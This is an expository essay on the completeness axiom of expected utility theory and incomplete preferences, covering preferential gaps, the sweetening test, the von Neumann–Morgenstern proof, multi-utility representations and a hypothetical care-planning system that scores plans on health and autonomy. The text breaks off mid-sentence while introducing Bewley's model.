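# The completeness axiom in expected utility theory and artificial agents with several objectives

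## Preferences, lotteries and the axioms of expected utility

Expected utility theory is the standard theory of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent following it assigns a number to how good each possible outcome would be. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. Economists have long used the theory to model people, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to model machines.

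The rule requires one number per outcome, and not all preferences can be represented by such numbers. The axioms are conditions on preferences that guarantee they can. Completeness requires that the agent either prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, counts it as part of orthodox decision theory and notes that people have long doubted it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, called it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms and developed a utility theory without it. The doubt matters in practice when a machine has to rank outcomes on several objectives at once.

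### Four ways to compare two options

The basic comparison, written X ≽ Y, means that the agent finds option X at least as preferred as option Y. Each of X ≽ Y and Y ≽ X can be true or false, which gives four possible combinations.

| Is X ≽ Y? | Is Y ≽ X? | Name | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for X | X ≻ Y |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for Y | Y ≻ X |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference | X ~ Y |
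| No | No | Preferential gap | X ∥ Y |

Completeness rules out only the last row. An agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between two options, but it must regard at least one of them as at least as good as the other.

Whether an agent that always chooses can have incomplete preferences depends on what "preference" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes revealed preference theory, popular among economists, on which preferences merely represent choices or dispositions to choose. On this view, an agent that must choose between any two options has complete preferences. But most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent can choose without having made any such judgement. For example, someone who picks from a menu with her eyes shut hasn't judged her dish to be at least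 as good as the others.

### The sweetening test

A preferential gap looks much like indifference in an agent's choices. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) gives the example of someone who can't compare an apple and an orange because their qualities differ. This person prefers neither fruit, yet isn't indifferent between them. Both relations are symmetrical, and both seem to leave the agent free to take either fruit. Gustafsson points out that if we relabelled every indifference in a well-behaved set of preferences as a gap, the new preferences would be equivalent for all practical purposes. The distinction matters only if gaps and indifference differ in some practical way.

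The test is how the agent responds to small improvements. A *sweetening* of X is an option just like X except that it is certainly better in some respect the agent cares about, such as the apple plus a coin. A *souring* is the reverse. Suppose the agent strictly prefers neither X nor Y, and is then offered a choice between Y and X+, a slight sweetening of X.

If the agent is indifferent between X and Y, it must strictly prefer X+ to Y, however slightly X+ improves on X. The proof assumes only that "at least as preferred as" is transitive. The agent prefers X+ to X and finds X at least as preferred as Y, so it finds X+ at least as preferred as Y. If it also found Y at least as preferred as X+, then X, which is at least as preferred as Y, would be at least as preferred as X+, contradicting the agent's strict preference for X+ over X.

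It follows that if the agent still has no strict preference between X+ and Y, it was never indifferent between X and Y in the first place. It had a gap. (Ethicists use the same device, under the name of the small-improvement argument, to argue that some goods are incomparable.)

The test is less informative when a sweetening does settle the choice, because the agent may have been indifferent or the sweetening may have been large enough to close a gap. Adding a new car to the apple, for example, would settle the choice for most people. The test therefore requires small improvements, and even then some gaps might be so thin that any change closes them. Gustafsson stipulates that such cases count as indifference, which seems harmless. A second assumption in the book matters more: if a rational agent's gap survives some souring of one option, it also survives some souring of the other. The idea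 is that perplexity about a comparison should be symmetrical.

### Lotteries and utilities

A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a 50% chance of $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. A sure thing counts as a lottery with a single outcome. Prizes can also be tickets to further lotteries. The theory then multiplies the probabilities of the successive stages and treats the whole as one lottery.

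A utility function *u* assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of a lottery L is the sum, over all its outcomes *o*, of probability times utility:

EU(L) = Σ p(*o*) · *u*(*o*)

Suppose someone's utilities for $100, $200 and $300 are 0, 0.7 and 1. The lottery above then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.44. This is less than 0.7, so this person would rather have $200 for certain.

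To rank lotteries, these numbers must measure how far apart the outcomes are as well as their order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with two pairs of outcomes, one with utilities 2 and 4, the other with utilities 0 and 5. At even chances, the first pair averages 3 and the second 2.5. If the numbers recorded only the order of the outcomes, the 5 could just as well be a 10, and the second pair would then average 5 and rank above the first.

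We can measure utility from preferences between lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can offer her a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and vary the odds until she is indifferent. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The end points are arbitrary. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and each new number is four times the old one, plus 1. Theorists therefore call utility unique "up to positive linear transformation". The relative distances between outcomes are fixed, but the zero point and the unit can be chosen freely, as with temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

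### The four axioms

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out conditions on preferences over lotteries under which an agent chooses as if it were maximising expected utility. Modern textbooks usually list four, and the theorem is that preferences satisfy all four if and only if they rank lotteries by the expected value of some utility function. Below, X, Y and Z are any lotteries, and *p*X + (1−*p*)Z is the lottery that yields X with probability *p* and Z otherwise.

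- *Completeness.* For all X and Y, X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X. An investor can rank any two portfolios, or else judge them equally good.
- *Transitivity.* If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z. Someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk also prefers tea to milk.
- *Independence.* For any Z and any *p* above 0 and below 1, X ≽ Y if and only if *p*X + (1−*p*)Z ≽ *p*Y + (1−*p*)Z. If the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, she also prefers a coin flip between Bangkok and staying at home to a coin flip between Amsterdam and staying at home.
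- *Continuity.* If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then there is some *p* between 0 and 1 such that the agent is indifferent between Y and *p*X + (1−*p*)Z. Some chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam as the alternative, is exactly as good as Bangkok.

All four axioms have critics. Completeness seems plausible for preferences between portfolios, which are all alike in kind. It seems much less plausible for options like those in the encyclopedia's example, where one makes two more people literate and the other lets two more people reach the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality governs the judgements an agent has but doesn't require the agent to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists, following Richard Jeffrey, require only that the gaps in an agent's preferences could be filled without violating the other requirements.

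An academic in one of Gustafsson's examples violates transitivity. He prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 to a full professorship at $5,000 because it pays a lot more. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant post because it brings more prestige for slightly less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate post for the same reason. These preferences form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers can represent them.

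The best-known problem for independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. One ticket is drawn from a hundred, numbered 1 to 100. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever happens, while the other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on the rest. Many people take the sure money. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and the other payouts stay the same. Many of the same people now take the option that can pay $2,500, since they risk ending up with nothing either way. Independence rules out this switch, because only the payout on tickets 35 to 100 has changed, and within each choice that payout is the same for both options.

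Continuity can seem implausible because most people deny that they would accept any risk of death, however small, for $10. According to the encyclopedia, however, these same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped.

### A system that scores plans on two objectives

A hypothetical system recommends care plans for elderly patients. It scores each plan on health and on autonomy, meaning how much control the patient keeps over her own life. Its designers have given it no exchange rate between the two. It ranks one plan at least as high as another exactly when the first scores at least as high on both objectives. It therefore strictly prefers one plan to another exactly when the first *dominates* the second, meaning that it scores at least as high on every objective and higher on at least one. The system is indifferent only between plans with identical scores.

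| Plan | Health | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| A+ | 9 | 3 |
| A | 8 | 2 |
| A− | 7 | 1 |
| B+ | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

The system prefers A+ to A because A+ scores higher on both health (9 against 8) and autonomy (3 against 2). It has no preference between A and B, because A scores higher on health (8 against 2) and B scores higher on autonomy (8 against 2). If the system were indifferent between A and B, it would prefer A+, a sweetening of A, to B. But it has no preference between A+ and B either, because A+ scores higher on health (9 against 2) and B scores higher on autonomy (8 against 3). So there is a gap between A and B.

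Another system might add the two scores. It would give A and B 10 points each and be indifferent between them, but it would give A+ 12 points and so prefer A+ to B. Neither system prefers A to B or B to A, so the difference between them shows only when the sweetened plan, A+, is compared with B.

The example also shows that gaps aren't transitive. The system has a gap between A+ and B and another between B and A, yet it strictly prefers A+ to A. If preferences are transitive, indifference can't follow this pattern. The gap between A and B is also so wide that even raising A's health score to 100 would not close it. A's autonomy would have to rise from 2 to 8. Some readers will find this gap too wide. It results from using pure dominance, and less cautious rules also leave gaps, but narrower ones.

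The system compares lotteries by calculating the expected score on each objective and applying dominance as before. An even chance of A or B has an expected health score of 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, and the same for autonomy. At (5,5) the lottery dominates C at (4,4), so the system prefers it to C, although it prefers neither A nor B to C. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* uses the same two-number format for outcomes, and the principle of negative dominance would rule out such a preference.

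Completeness fails here. Transitivity holds, and so does independence, because mixing two plans with the same third plan shrinks the differences between their scores but never reverses them. Continuity holds in some cases but not in others. An even chance of A+ or A− scores (8,2), the same as A, as the axiom requires. But no lottery between a plan at (5,4) and a plan at (3,3) is level with C at (4,4), because any chance of the (3,3) plan brings the expected autonomy score below 4. Theorists who give up completeness therefore tend to restate continuity in terms of limits: if each lottery in a series is at least as preferred as Y, and the series approaches X, then X is at least as preferred as Y. The system satisfies that version.

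Suppose a clinic needs a plan by noon and the candidates are A+, B+ and C, none of which dominates another. Bales, Cohen and Handfield observe in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences* that orthodox decision theory offers no advice to an agent in this position, since standard treatments class it as irrational. The software will still recommend something. If its designers haven't decided how it should choose, its choice may depend on the order of the list, or on a weighted sum that a programmer added to break ties. That sum would set an exchange rate between a patient's health and her control over her own life, without anybody having defended it. Repeated choices can also leave the patient worse off. The system's preferences don't rule out replacing plan A with B, or later replacing B with A−, which is worse than A on both objectives.

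## What completeness does in the expected utility theorem

The usual proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem builds the utility function using the method that gave Bangkok a utility of 0.75. For each option, we look for a lottery between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good as that option. Completeness is one of the axioms that guarantee such a lottery exists.

### How the proof gives each option a number

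An agent that satisfies all four axioms and faces finitely many possible outcomes can rank them from best to worst, because its preferences are complete and transitive. (If the agent is indifferent between all the outcomes, every option gets the same number and there is nothing to prove.) Let L(*p*) be the lottery that yields the best outcome with probability *p* and the worst outcome otherwise.

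The agent prefers L(*p*) to L(*q*) whenever *p* is greater than *q*. For example, L(0.7) and L(0.5) share a 50% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst. In the remaining 20%, L(0.7) yields the best outcome and L(0.5) yields the worst. Independence implies that the shared part makes no difference, so the agent prefers L(0.7).

Now take any option X and sort the values of *p* into two sets. The upper set contains every *p* at which the agent finds L(*p*) at least as preferred as X. It includes 1, because no option is better than the best outcome. The lower set contains every *p* at which the agent finds X at least as preferred as L(*p*), and it includes 0. The proof then combines three facts:

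- *Both sets are closed*, meaning that they contain their own end points. This is a form of continuity. If the agent finds L(*p*) at least as preferred as X when *p* is 0.61, 0.601, 0.6001 and so on, it must also do so when *p* is 0.6.
- *Together the sets cover every value from 0 to 1.* This is where completeness enters. At each *p* the agent must find at least one of L(*p*) and X at least as preferred as the other.
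- *Two non-empty closed sets that cover an interval must share a point.* If the lower set stops at 0.6, for example, the upper set has to contain everything above 0.6. Since it is closed, it contains 0.6 as well.

So some value of *p* belongs to both sets, and at that value the agent is indifferent between L(*p*) and X. There can be only one such value, because the agent always prefers a lottery with a higher *p*. That value is the utility of X, written *u*(X).

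These numbers rank the options in the agent's order of preference. The agent is indifferent between X and L(*u*(X)), and between Y and L(*u*(Y)). By transitivity, it ranks X and Y as it ranks the two lotteries, so it prefers whichever option has the higher number.

The numbers also average correctly. Consider a lottery that yields X with probability α and Y otherwise. Independence lets us replace X with L(*u*(X)) and Y with L(*u*(Y)), which leaves a two-stage lottery between the best and worst outcomes. Its overall chance of the best outcome is the utility of the original lottery:

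*u*(αX + (1−α)Y) = α · *u*(X) + (1−α) · *u*(Y)

This is the expected utility rule. For example, take the system that adds a care plan's health and autonomy scores, and suppose the best plan scores (10,10) and the worst (0,0). L(*p*) then has an expected total of 20*p*. Plan A totals 10, so its utility is 0.5. A+ totals 12 and C totals 8, so their utilities are 0.6 and 0.4. A coin flip between A+ and C has an expected total of 10, so its utility is 0.5, halfway between theirs.

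The encyclopedia entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* explains that the theorem's utilities are cardinal only because they reflect probabilities in lotteries. A utility of 0.5 for plan A therefore doesn't mean that plan A does half as much good as the best plan.

The textbook version of continuity, listed among the four axioms, makes the role of completeness hard to see. If every option lies between the best and worst outcomes, this version implies that the agent is indifferent between each option and some gamble over those two outcomes. The gamble's probability of the best outcome gives the option a number, without assuming completeness. The agent can then compare any two options by their numbers, so completeness follows from the other axioms. Stating continuity in terms of closed sets keeps the two assumptions separate.

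### Where the proof fails for the care-planning system

The system that uses dominance has no exchange rate between health and autonomy. L(*p*) has an expected score of 10*p* on each objective, while plan A scores 8 on health and 2 on autonomy. The system ranks L(*p*) at least as high as A when L(*p*) scores at least as high on both objectives, which requires *p* to be at least 0.8. It ranks A at least as high as L(*p*) when A scores at least as high on both, which requires *p* to be at most 0.2.

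Both sets are closed, but neither contains any value between 0.2 and 0.8, so they don't overlap. At *p* = 0.5, for example, the lottery scores (5,5), which is worse than A on health and better on autonomy. At 0.8 the lottery scores (8,8), and the system strictly prefers it to A. At 0.2 it scores (2,2), and the system strictly prefers A. The system isn't indifferent at any value of *p*, so A has no utility number.

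| Plan | Scores | Plan at least as preferred as L(*p*) | L(*p*) at least as preferred as plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (9,3) | up to 0.3 | from 0.9 |
| A | (8,2) | up to 0.2 | from 0.8 |
| B | (2,8) | up to 0.2 | from 0.8 |
| C | (4,4) | up to 0.4 | from 0.4 |

Plan C does have a utility, 0.4, because its two scores are equal and L(0.4) matches them exactly.

Giving each plan an interval instead of a number, such as 0.2 to 0.8 for A, does not capture all of the system's preferences. A and B have the same interval, yet the system prefers A+ to A and has a gap between A+ and B. No rule based only on the intervals could produce both results.

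The width of such an interval is still a useful measure of how incomplete someone's preferences are. *Comparative Incompleteness* (Karni and Vierø, 2022) proposes measures of this kind. One compares a bet on an uncertain event with lotteries that offer the same prizes at known odds, and records the range of odds over which the person prefers neither. That range reflects doubt about how likely the event is. Another takes a lottery with known odds and records the range of sure payments that the person ranks neither above nor below it. This second range reflects doubt about how to value risk. The corresponding width is 0.6 for plan A and zero for plan C.

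There is some evidence that people have such ranges. Karni and Vierø describe a 2019 experiment in which Cettolin and Riedl asked people to choose between a bet, a lottery with the same prizes, and an even mixture of the two. They repeated the choice with different odds for the lottery. Someone with complete preferences should be indifferent at only one level of odds, so they should choose the mixture repeatedly only if they like mixtures. In that case, they should also be willing to pay a little to keep them. About half of the participants chose the mixture several times but refused at least once to pay for it, which fits incomplete preferences better.

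### Doubts about the axiom from its own theorists

Aumann gave an example with the same structure as the calculation for plan A. Someone prefers a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea. If the odds are reversed, she prefers the lottery. She may still be unwilling to name the exact odds at which the two are equally good, and Aumann doubted that rationality requires her to. He thought that completeness, like some of the other axioms, describes people inaccurately, but it was the one he also found hard to accept as an ideal. Some choices involve far-fetched situations that a person will never face, and others are too complex for her to judge by intuition.

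Von Neumann and Morgenstern also had doubts about completeness. Karni and Vierø quote their remark that it may be more realistic to allow for someone who can say neither which of two alternatives she prefers nor that they are equally desirable. They conceded less than Aumann did, since an axiom can be unrealistic about how people choose and still describe how they ought to choose.

A defender of completeness could reply that the cocoa drinker has an exact break-even point but hasn't discovered it. That may be true of some people, but it can't be true of the care-planning system, because its designers specified its ranking rule in full and the rule contains no exchange rate.

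The theorem gives no reason to accept completeness, because it only shows what follows from the axioms. Defenders of completeness need a separate argument, such as the claim that others can exploit an agent with preferential gaps through a series of trades.

### Aumann's one-way utility

Without completeness, it is often still possible to find a utility function that agrees with all the preferences an agent does have. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, calls such a function an "Aumann utility". It satisfies two conditions:

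- if X ≻ Y, then EU(X) > EU(Y)
- if X ~ Y, then EU(X) = EU(Y)

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, these implications also hold in the other direction, so we can work out the agent's preferences from the utilities, but we can't do this with an Aumann utility.

The sum of the two scores is an Aumann utility for the dominance system, because a plan that dominates another has a higher total and plans with identical scores have identical totals. But A has a total of 10 and C has a total of 8, which implies a strict preference for A, although the system has no preference between them. A and B both have a total of 10, which implies indifference, although the system isn't indifferent between them.

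Many other utility functions are also consistent with every preference the system has. If health has a weight of 0.7 and autonomy 0.3, A scores 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and B scores 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. Swapping the weights gives A 3.8 and B 6.2, which reverses their ranking. But when preferences are complete, two utility functions for the same agent can differ only in their zero point and unit.

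The weights must be positive. If health had all the weight, L(0.8) and plan A would both score 8, even though the system strictly prefers L(0.8).

An Aumann utility is still useful for making choices. Evren, following Aumann, points out that an agent that maximises one always chooses a *maximal* option, meaning that the agent strictly prefers no other available option to it. If the agent strictly preferred another available option, that option would have a higher expected utility. The clinic choosing between A+, B+ and C could therefore add the scores and take A+ or B+ without acting against the system's preferences.

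The function can't identify all the maximal options. C is maximal too, since neither A+ nor B+ dominates it. But if the weights are positive and sum to 1, at least one of A+ and B+ scores 6 or more, while C always scores 4, so no such weighted sum selects C. A single function also can't show which pairs of options the agent is undecided about. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2004) uses a set of utility functions instead of one to recover these gaps also.

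In a 1964 correction, Aumann reported that one of the theorems in his original paper was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. The care-planning system meets the first condition because two linear functions, expected health and expected autonomy, define its preferences.

### How continuity can force completeness

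Someone who doubts completeness might hope to delete it and leave the other axioms alone. Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved a result that limits this. Giarlotta and Watson (2020), in *A bi-preference interplay between transitivity and completeness*, set out its conditions. The agent's preferences are transitive, every option is at least as preferred as itself, and the agent strictly prefers at least one option to another. The space of options is connected, which means that it doesn't fall into separate pieces. Lotteries over a fixed set of outcomes form a connected space, because we can move gradually from any lottery to any other by shifting probability. The last two conditions concern continuity:

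- *The closed condition.* This is the limit version of continuity that the care-planning system satisfies, applied in both directions: it covers series of options at most as preferred as Y as well as series of options at least as preferred as Y.
- *The open condition.* If the agent strictly prefers X to Y, it also strictly prefers to Y every option close enough to X, and it strictly prefers X to every option close enough to Y.

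Schmeidler proved that any preferences meeting all these conditions are complete. The result is surprising because the continuity conditions are, as *Connected Incomplete Preferences* (2020) describes them, "seemingly innocuous".

The proof uses the fact that, in a connected space, a set that is both open and closed must be either empty or the whole space. Suppose the agent has a gap between V and W. The set of options strictly worse than both is open, by the open condition.

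The set of options that are *at most as preferred* as both V and W is closed, by the closed condition, and it is the same set as before. If it contained an option Z that the agent found exactly as good as V, then W would be at least as preferred as Z, and so at least as preferred as V, which contradicts the gap.

The set is therefore both open and closed. V isn't worse than itself, so the set can't be the whole space and must be empty. This means no option is worse than both V and W. If there is a worst outcome, this is a contradiction, because that outcome would be worse than both. If there is no worst outcome, a similar argument shows that when the agent strictly prefers X to Y, every option is either worse than X or better than Y. Together with the first result, this also rules out the gap.

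The care-planning system has gaps, so it must break one of the conditions. It breaks the open condition and satisfies all the others. At *p* = 0.8, the lottery scores (8,8), and the system strictly prefers it to plan A, which scores (8,2). At *p* = 0.799, the lottery scores (7.99,7.99), which is slightly worse than A on health, and the strict preference becomes a gap. The same thing happens however small the reduction in *p*.

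*Continuity and Completeness under Risk* (Dubra, 2010) proves a version for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, replacing the open condition with the *Archimedean* axiom. Under this axiom, an agent that strictly prefers X to Y must still prefer X to Y after X is mixed with a small enough chance of any third lottery. The care-planning system violates this axiom too. Adding even a one-in-a-million chance of the worst plan to L(0.8) brings its expected health score below 8, so the system no longer prefers the lottery to A.

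Dubra showed that if transitive, non-trivial preferences satisfy independence, then any two of these conditions imply the third: completeness, the Archimedean axiom and a closedness condition on mixtures. Karni and Safra (2015), in *Continuity, completeness, betweenness and cone-monotonicity*, derived the same result from an axiom weaker than independence, which says roughly that a mixture of two lotteries ranks between them. McCarthy and Mikkola (2017), in *Continuity and completeness of strongly independent preorders*, extended Dubra's result to infinitely many dimensions, using a slightly stronger Archimedean condition.

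### Choosing which continuity condition to keep

Anyone who gives up completeness must therefore also give up part of continuity or change how the preference relations are defined. The care-planning system satisfies the closed condition. Suppose we changed its rule so that it strictly preferred one plan to another only when the first scored higher on *both* objectives, and was indifferent only when the scores were identical. It would then satisfy the open condition, because a small enough change can't remove a lead on both objectives. But it would prefer L(*p*) to plan A at every *p* above 0.8 and not at 0.8 itself, which violates the closed condition.

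This second rule has an obvious drawback for a clinic. It leaves a gap between plans at (8,8) and (8,2), although the first plan gives the patient far more control over her life without making her health any worse. The first rule handles this case correctly, but it produces strict preferences that depend on exact ties. If the scores are estimates, exact ties will be rare and the two rules will seldom disagree. No finite record of choices could establish which condition an agent satisfies, since the conditions concern what happens in the limit.

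Schmeidler's theorem would support completeness if rationality required both continuity conditions. But the conditions may seem innocuous only because we are used to thinking about complete preferences. If preferences are complete, every option is either strictly better than Y or at most as good as Y. The first set is open exactly when the second is closed, so the two conditions are equivalent. They can differ only when preferences are incomplete, so a person who finds both obvious may already be assuming completeness.

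Changing which options count as "close" doesn't help. Giarlotta and Watson show that if an agent has gaps in its preferences and at least one strict preference, any definition of closeness that satisfies both continuity conditions splits the space of options into disconnected pieces. Gradual changes in probability would then no longer link every lottery to every other.

Karni and Vierø, drawing on earlier work by Karni and Galaabaatar, keep both conditions by changing what "at least as preferred" means. They start from strict preference and count X as at least as preferred as Y when every option the agent strictly prefers to X is one it also strictly prefers to Y. Suppose again that strict preference requires a higher score on both objectives. Anything that beats (8,8) on both also beats plan A on both, so (8,8) is at least as preferred as A. A is not at least as preferred as (8,8), because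 A+ at (9,3) beats A on both objectives but doesn't beat (8,8) on autonomy. Under the standard definitions, (8,8) would therefore be strictly preferred to A, but here it isn't, because the two tie on health. On this approach, an agent's preferences can be continuous in both senses and still incomplete, but "at least as preferred" can now hold in one direction only without the agent having a strict preference.

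Most theorists keep the standard definitions and choose one of the conditions. Dubra and colleagues assume the closed condition, and Evren assumes the open one. The choice affects how well weighted sums work. Evren shows that under the closed condition, some utility functions in the set may give two lotteries the same expected utility even though the agent strictly prefers one. The care-planning system's health score is such a function, so maximising it alone could lead the system to choose plan A when L(0.8) was available.

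## How economists model incomplete preferences

In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) show that an observer may be able to tell from an agent's choices whether it is indifferent or indecisive, their word for having a preferential gap. They argue against a belief they describe as common in economics, that completeness is almost trivial on the revealed preference view because every forced choice counts as a ranking.

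### What choices reveal

An observer who infers a preference from every choice can mistake transitive but incomplete preferences for intransitive ones. Suppose the care-planning system picks B from a menu of A and B, and later picks A− from a menu of B and A−. Both picks are consistent with its preferences, because it has a gap between the plans on each menu. The observer would conclude that the system prefers A− to B and B to A. But the system always picks A over A−, so the observer would find a cycle. Evren credits the economist Michael Mandler with the point that indecision can make choices look intransitive.

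An observer learns more from the full set of options that an agent would be willing to choose from each menu. The standard consistency condition on these sets is the weak axiom of revealed preference. If the agent is willing to choose X from some menu that also contains Y, the axiom requires it to be willing to choose X from every menu that contains X and from which it is willing to choose Y.

The care-planning system violates this axiom. It is willing to choose either option from a menu of A and B. When A+ is added to the menu, it is willing to choose A+ or B but not A, because A+ dominates A. An agent indifferent between A and B would reject both once A+ was available. This is the sweetening test applied to choices from menus instead of stated preferences.

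Eliaz and Ok build their theory on a weaker axiom, which the system satisfies. Whenever the system rejects an option, it accepts another option from the same menu, and it never accepts the rejected option when that other option is available. For example, it rejects A from the larger menu, and it never accepts A when A+ is available.

If two options are interchangeable on every menu, an observer can't tell from the agent's choices whether she is indifferent between them or finds them incomparable. Eliaz and Ok's theory treats such cases as indifference. *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference* (2016) shows that this convention doesn't restrict which choices the theory can explain. A harder, practical problem is that someone who picks one item from a menu doesn't reveal what else she would have accepted.

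### The multi-utility theorem

Dubra and colleagues proved the central theorem about representing incomplete preferences with a set of utility functions. It applies to lotteries over finitely many outcomes and over some infinite sets of outcomes, such as all sums of money from $0 to $100. The preferences must be transitive and satisfy independence, and every lottery must be at least as preferred as itself. They must also satisfy a form of the closed condition on continuity that lets both lotteries vary. If each lottery in one series is at least as preferred as its counterpart in another, and the two series approach X and Y respectively, then X must be at least as preferred as Y.

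Preferences meet these conditions if and only if there is a set *U* of continuous utility functions such that, for all lotteries X and Y,

X ≽ Y if and only if EUᵤ(X) ≥ EUᵤ(Y) for every *u* in *U*,

where EUᵤ(X) is the expected utility of X calculated with the function *u*. The agent strictly prefers X to Y when every function ranks X at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. It is indifferent when every function ranks them equally. It has a gap when one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher. If one function is enough, the preferences are complete and the formula reduces to von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

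Evren compares an agent with incomplete preferences to a coalition whose members each have complete preferences but which acts only on unanimous judgements. Leonetti's *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) traces the idea to a passage in von Neumann and Morgenstern, who didn't work out the details. It also answers a question that Dubra and colleagues left open, about lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from any set of outcomes. A similar theorem holds if the outcomes in the set can be put in a numbered list, finite or infinite, but it fails for larger sets.

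### The geometry of incomplete preferences

Independence implies that the preference between two lotteries depends only on the difference between them. Suppose X ≽ Y and X − Y = X′ − Y′. By independence, we can mix X and Y equally with Y′, which gives ½X + ½Y′ ≽ ½Y + ½Y′. Since X + Y′ = X′ + Y, the left side is the same lottery as ½X′ + ½Y. So ½X′ + ½Y ≽ ½Y′ + ½Y, and by independence again we can remove the shared ½Y to get X′ ≽ Y′.

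We can therefore describe the agent's preferences by the set of changes it finds acceptable, which are those that take it to something it likes at least as much as what it had. By transitivity, the sum of two acceptable changes is also acceptable. By independence, an acceptable change stays acceptable when it is made larger or smaller. The acceptable changes therefore form a convex cone, and continuity means that the cone includes its boundary. In *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, Nau (2006) derives such a cone for lotteries whose prizes can also depend on uncertain events.

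For the care-planning system, we can draw each change as an arrow with a health part and an autonomy part. The cone is the quarter of the plane where neither part is negative. The change from A to A+ is (1,1), which lies inside the cone. The change from B to A is (6,−6), and the change from A to B is (−6,6). Neither lies inside the cone, so there is a gap between A and B.

The utility functions come from straight lines through the cone's point that have the whole cone on one side. Each line corresponds to a utility function that counts changes on the cone's side as gains and changes on the other side as losses. If an arrow lies outside a closed convex cone, some such line separates it from the cone, so at least one utility function counts that change as a loss. It follows that a change is acceptable exactly when no function counts it as a loss, which is the theorem's formula. (With more than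 two dimensions, planes and their higher-dimensional counterparts replace the lines.)

Completeness requires that, for every change, either the change or its reverse be acceptable. As Nau explains, the cone of acceptable changes then widens to a half-space. A half-space has only one boundary, so the set of utility functions shrinks to one.

### Two scores or infinitely many

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. From any set, we can generate more functions by multiplying its members by positive numbers, adding constants, averaging and taking limits. Leonetti states the uniqueness result that two sets represent the same preferences if and only if they generate the same collection of functions this way.

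The care-planning system illustrates this. Its health score and autonomy score form a set of two functions that represents its preferences. So does the infinite set containing every weighted average of the two scores:

| Weight on health | A+ | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

A+ scores higher than A at every weight. It scores higher than B at some weights and lower at others, which gives the gap between A+ and B. In general, if one plan scores at least as high as another on both objectives, its weighted average is at least as high at every weight. The converse also holds, because putting all the weight on one objective makes the weighted average equal to the score on that objective. A plan whose average is at least as high at every weight must therefore score at least as high on both objectives.

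We therefore can't infer how many objectives an agent has from the size of the set, because two objectives can give the same preferences as a continuum of possible exchange rates between them.

Removing some exchange rates at the extremes does make a difference. Suppose the designers decide that the weight on health should be between 0.25 and 0.75, inclusive. Plan C scores 4 at every weight, while A+ and B+ each score at least 4.5 throughout this range, so the system now strictly prefers both to C. It still can't rank A+ against B+, because A+ scores 7.5 and B+ scores 4.5 when health has a weight of 0.75, and the scores swap at 0.25. The clinic that needs a plan by noon now has two candidates instead of three, and the designers haven't had to name an exact exchange rate.

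Manzini and Mariotti (2008), in *On the Representation of Incomplete Preferences over Risky Alternatives*, instead give each lottery an interval of utilities. An agent prefers one lottery to another when the first lottery's whole interval lies above the second's. This works better for an agent that ranks everything on one scale but reads the scale imprecisely than for one with conflicting objectives. Evren points out that the approach rules out preferences with gaps between every pair of three lotteries but a strict preference for an even chance of the first two over the third. The care-planning system's preferences over A, B and C are of this kind.

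If the agent has no preference between A and C or between B and C, the lower ends of the intervals for A and B are no higher than the upper end for C. If the ends of the intervals average in the usual way, the lower end for a mixture of A and B is also no higher than the upper end for C. Similarly, the mixture's upper end is no lower than C's lower end, so the two intervals must overlap. Intervals also conflict with independence. Suppose X has the interval 0.8 to 0.9 and Y has 0.5 to 0.6, so the agent prefers X. Now replace each with a 10% chance of itself and a 90% chance of a lottery with the interval 0 to 1. The intervals become 0.08 to 0.99 and 0.05 to 0.96, which overlap, so the agent no longer prefers either option.

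### Gaps that come from beliefs

So far the probabilities have been known. The economist Truman Bewley developed a model in 1986 for agents that don't know them. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, summarise it with a formula that reverses the roles of probability and utility in the multi-utility theorem. The agent has one utility function *u* and a set Π of probability distributions, and

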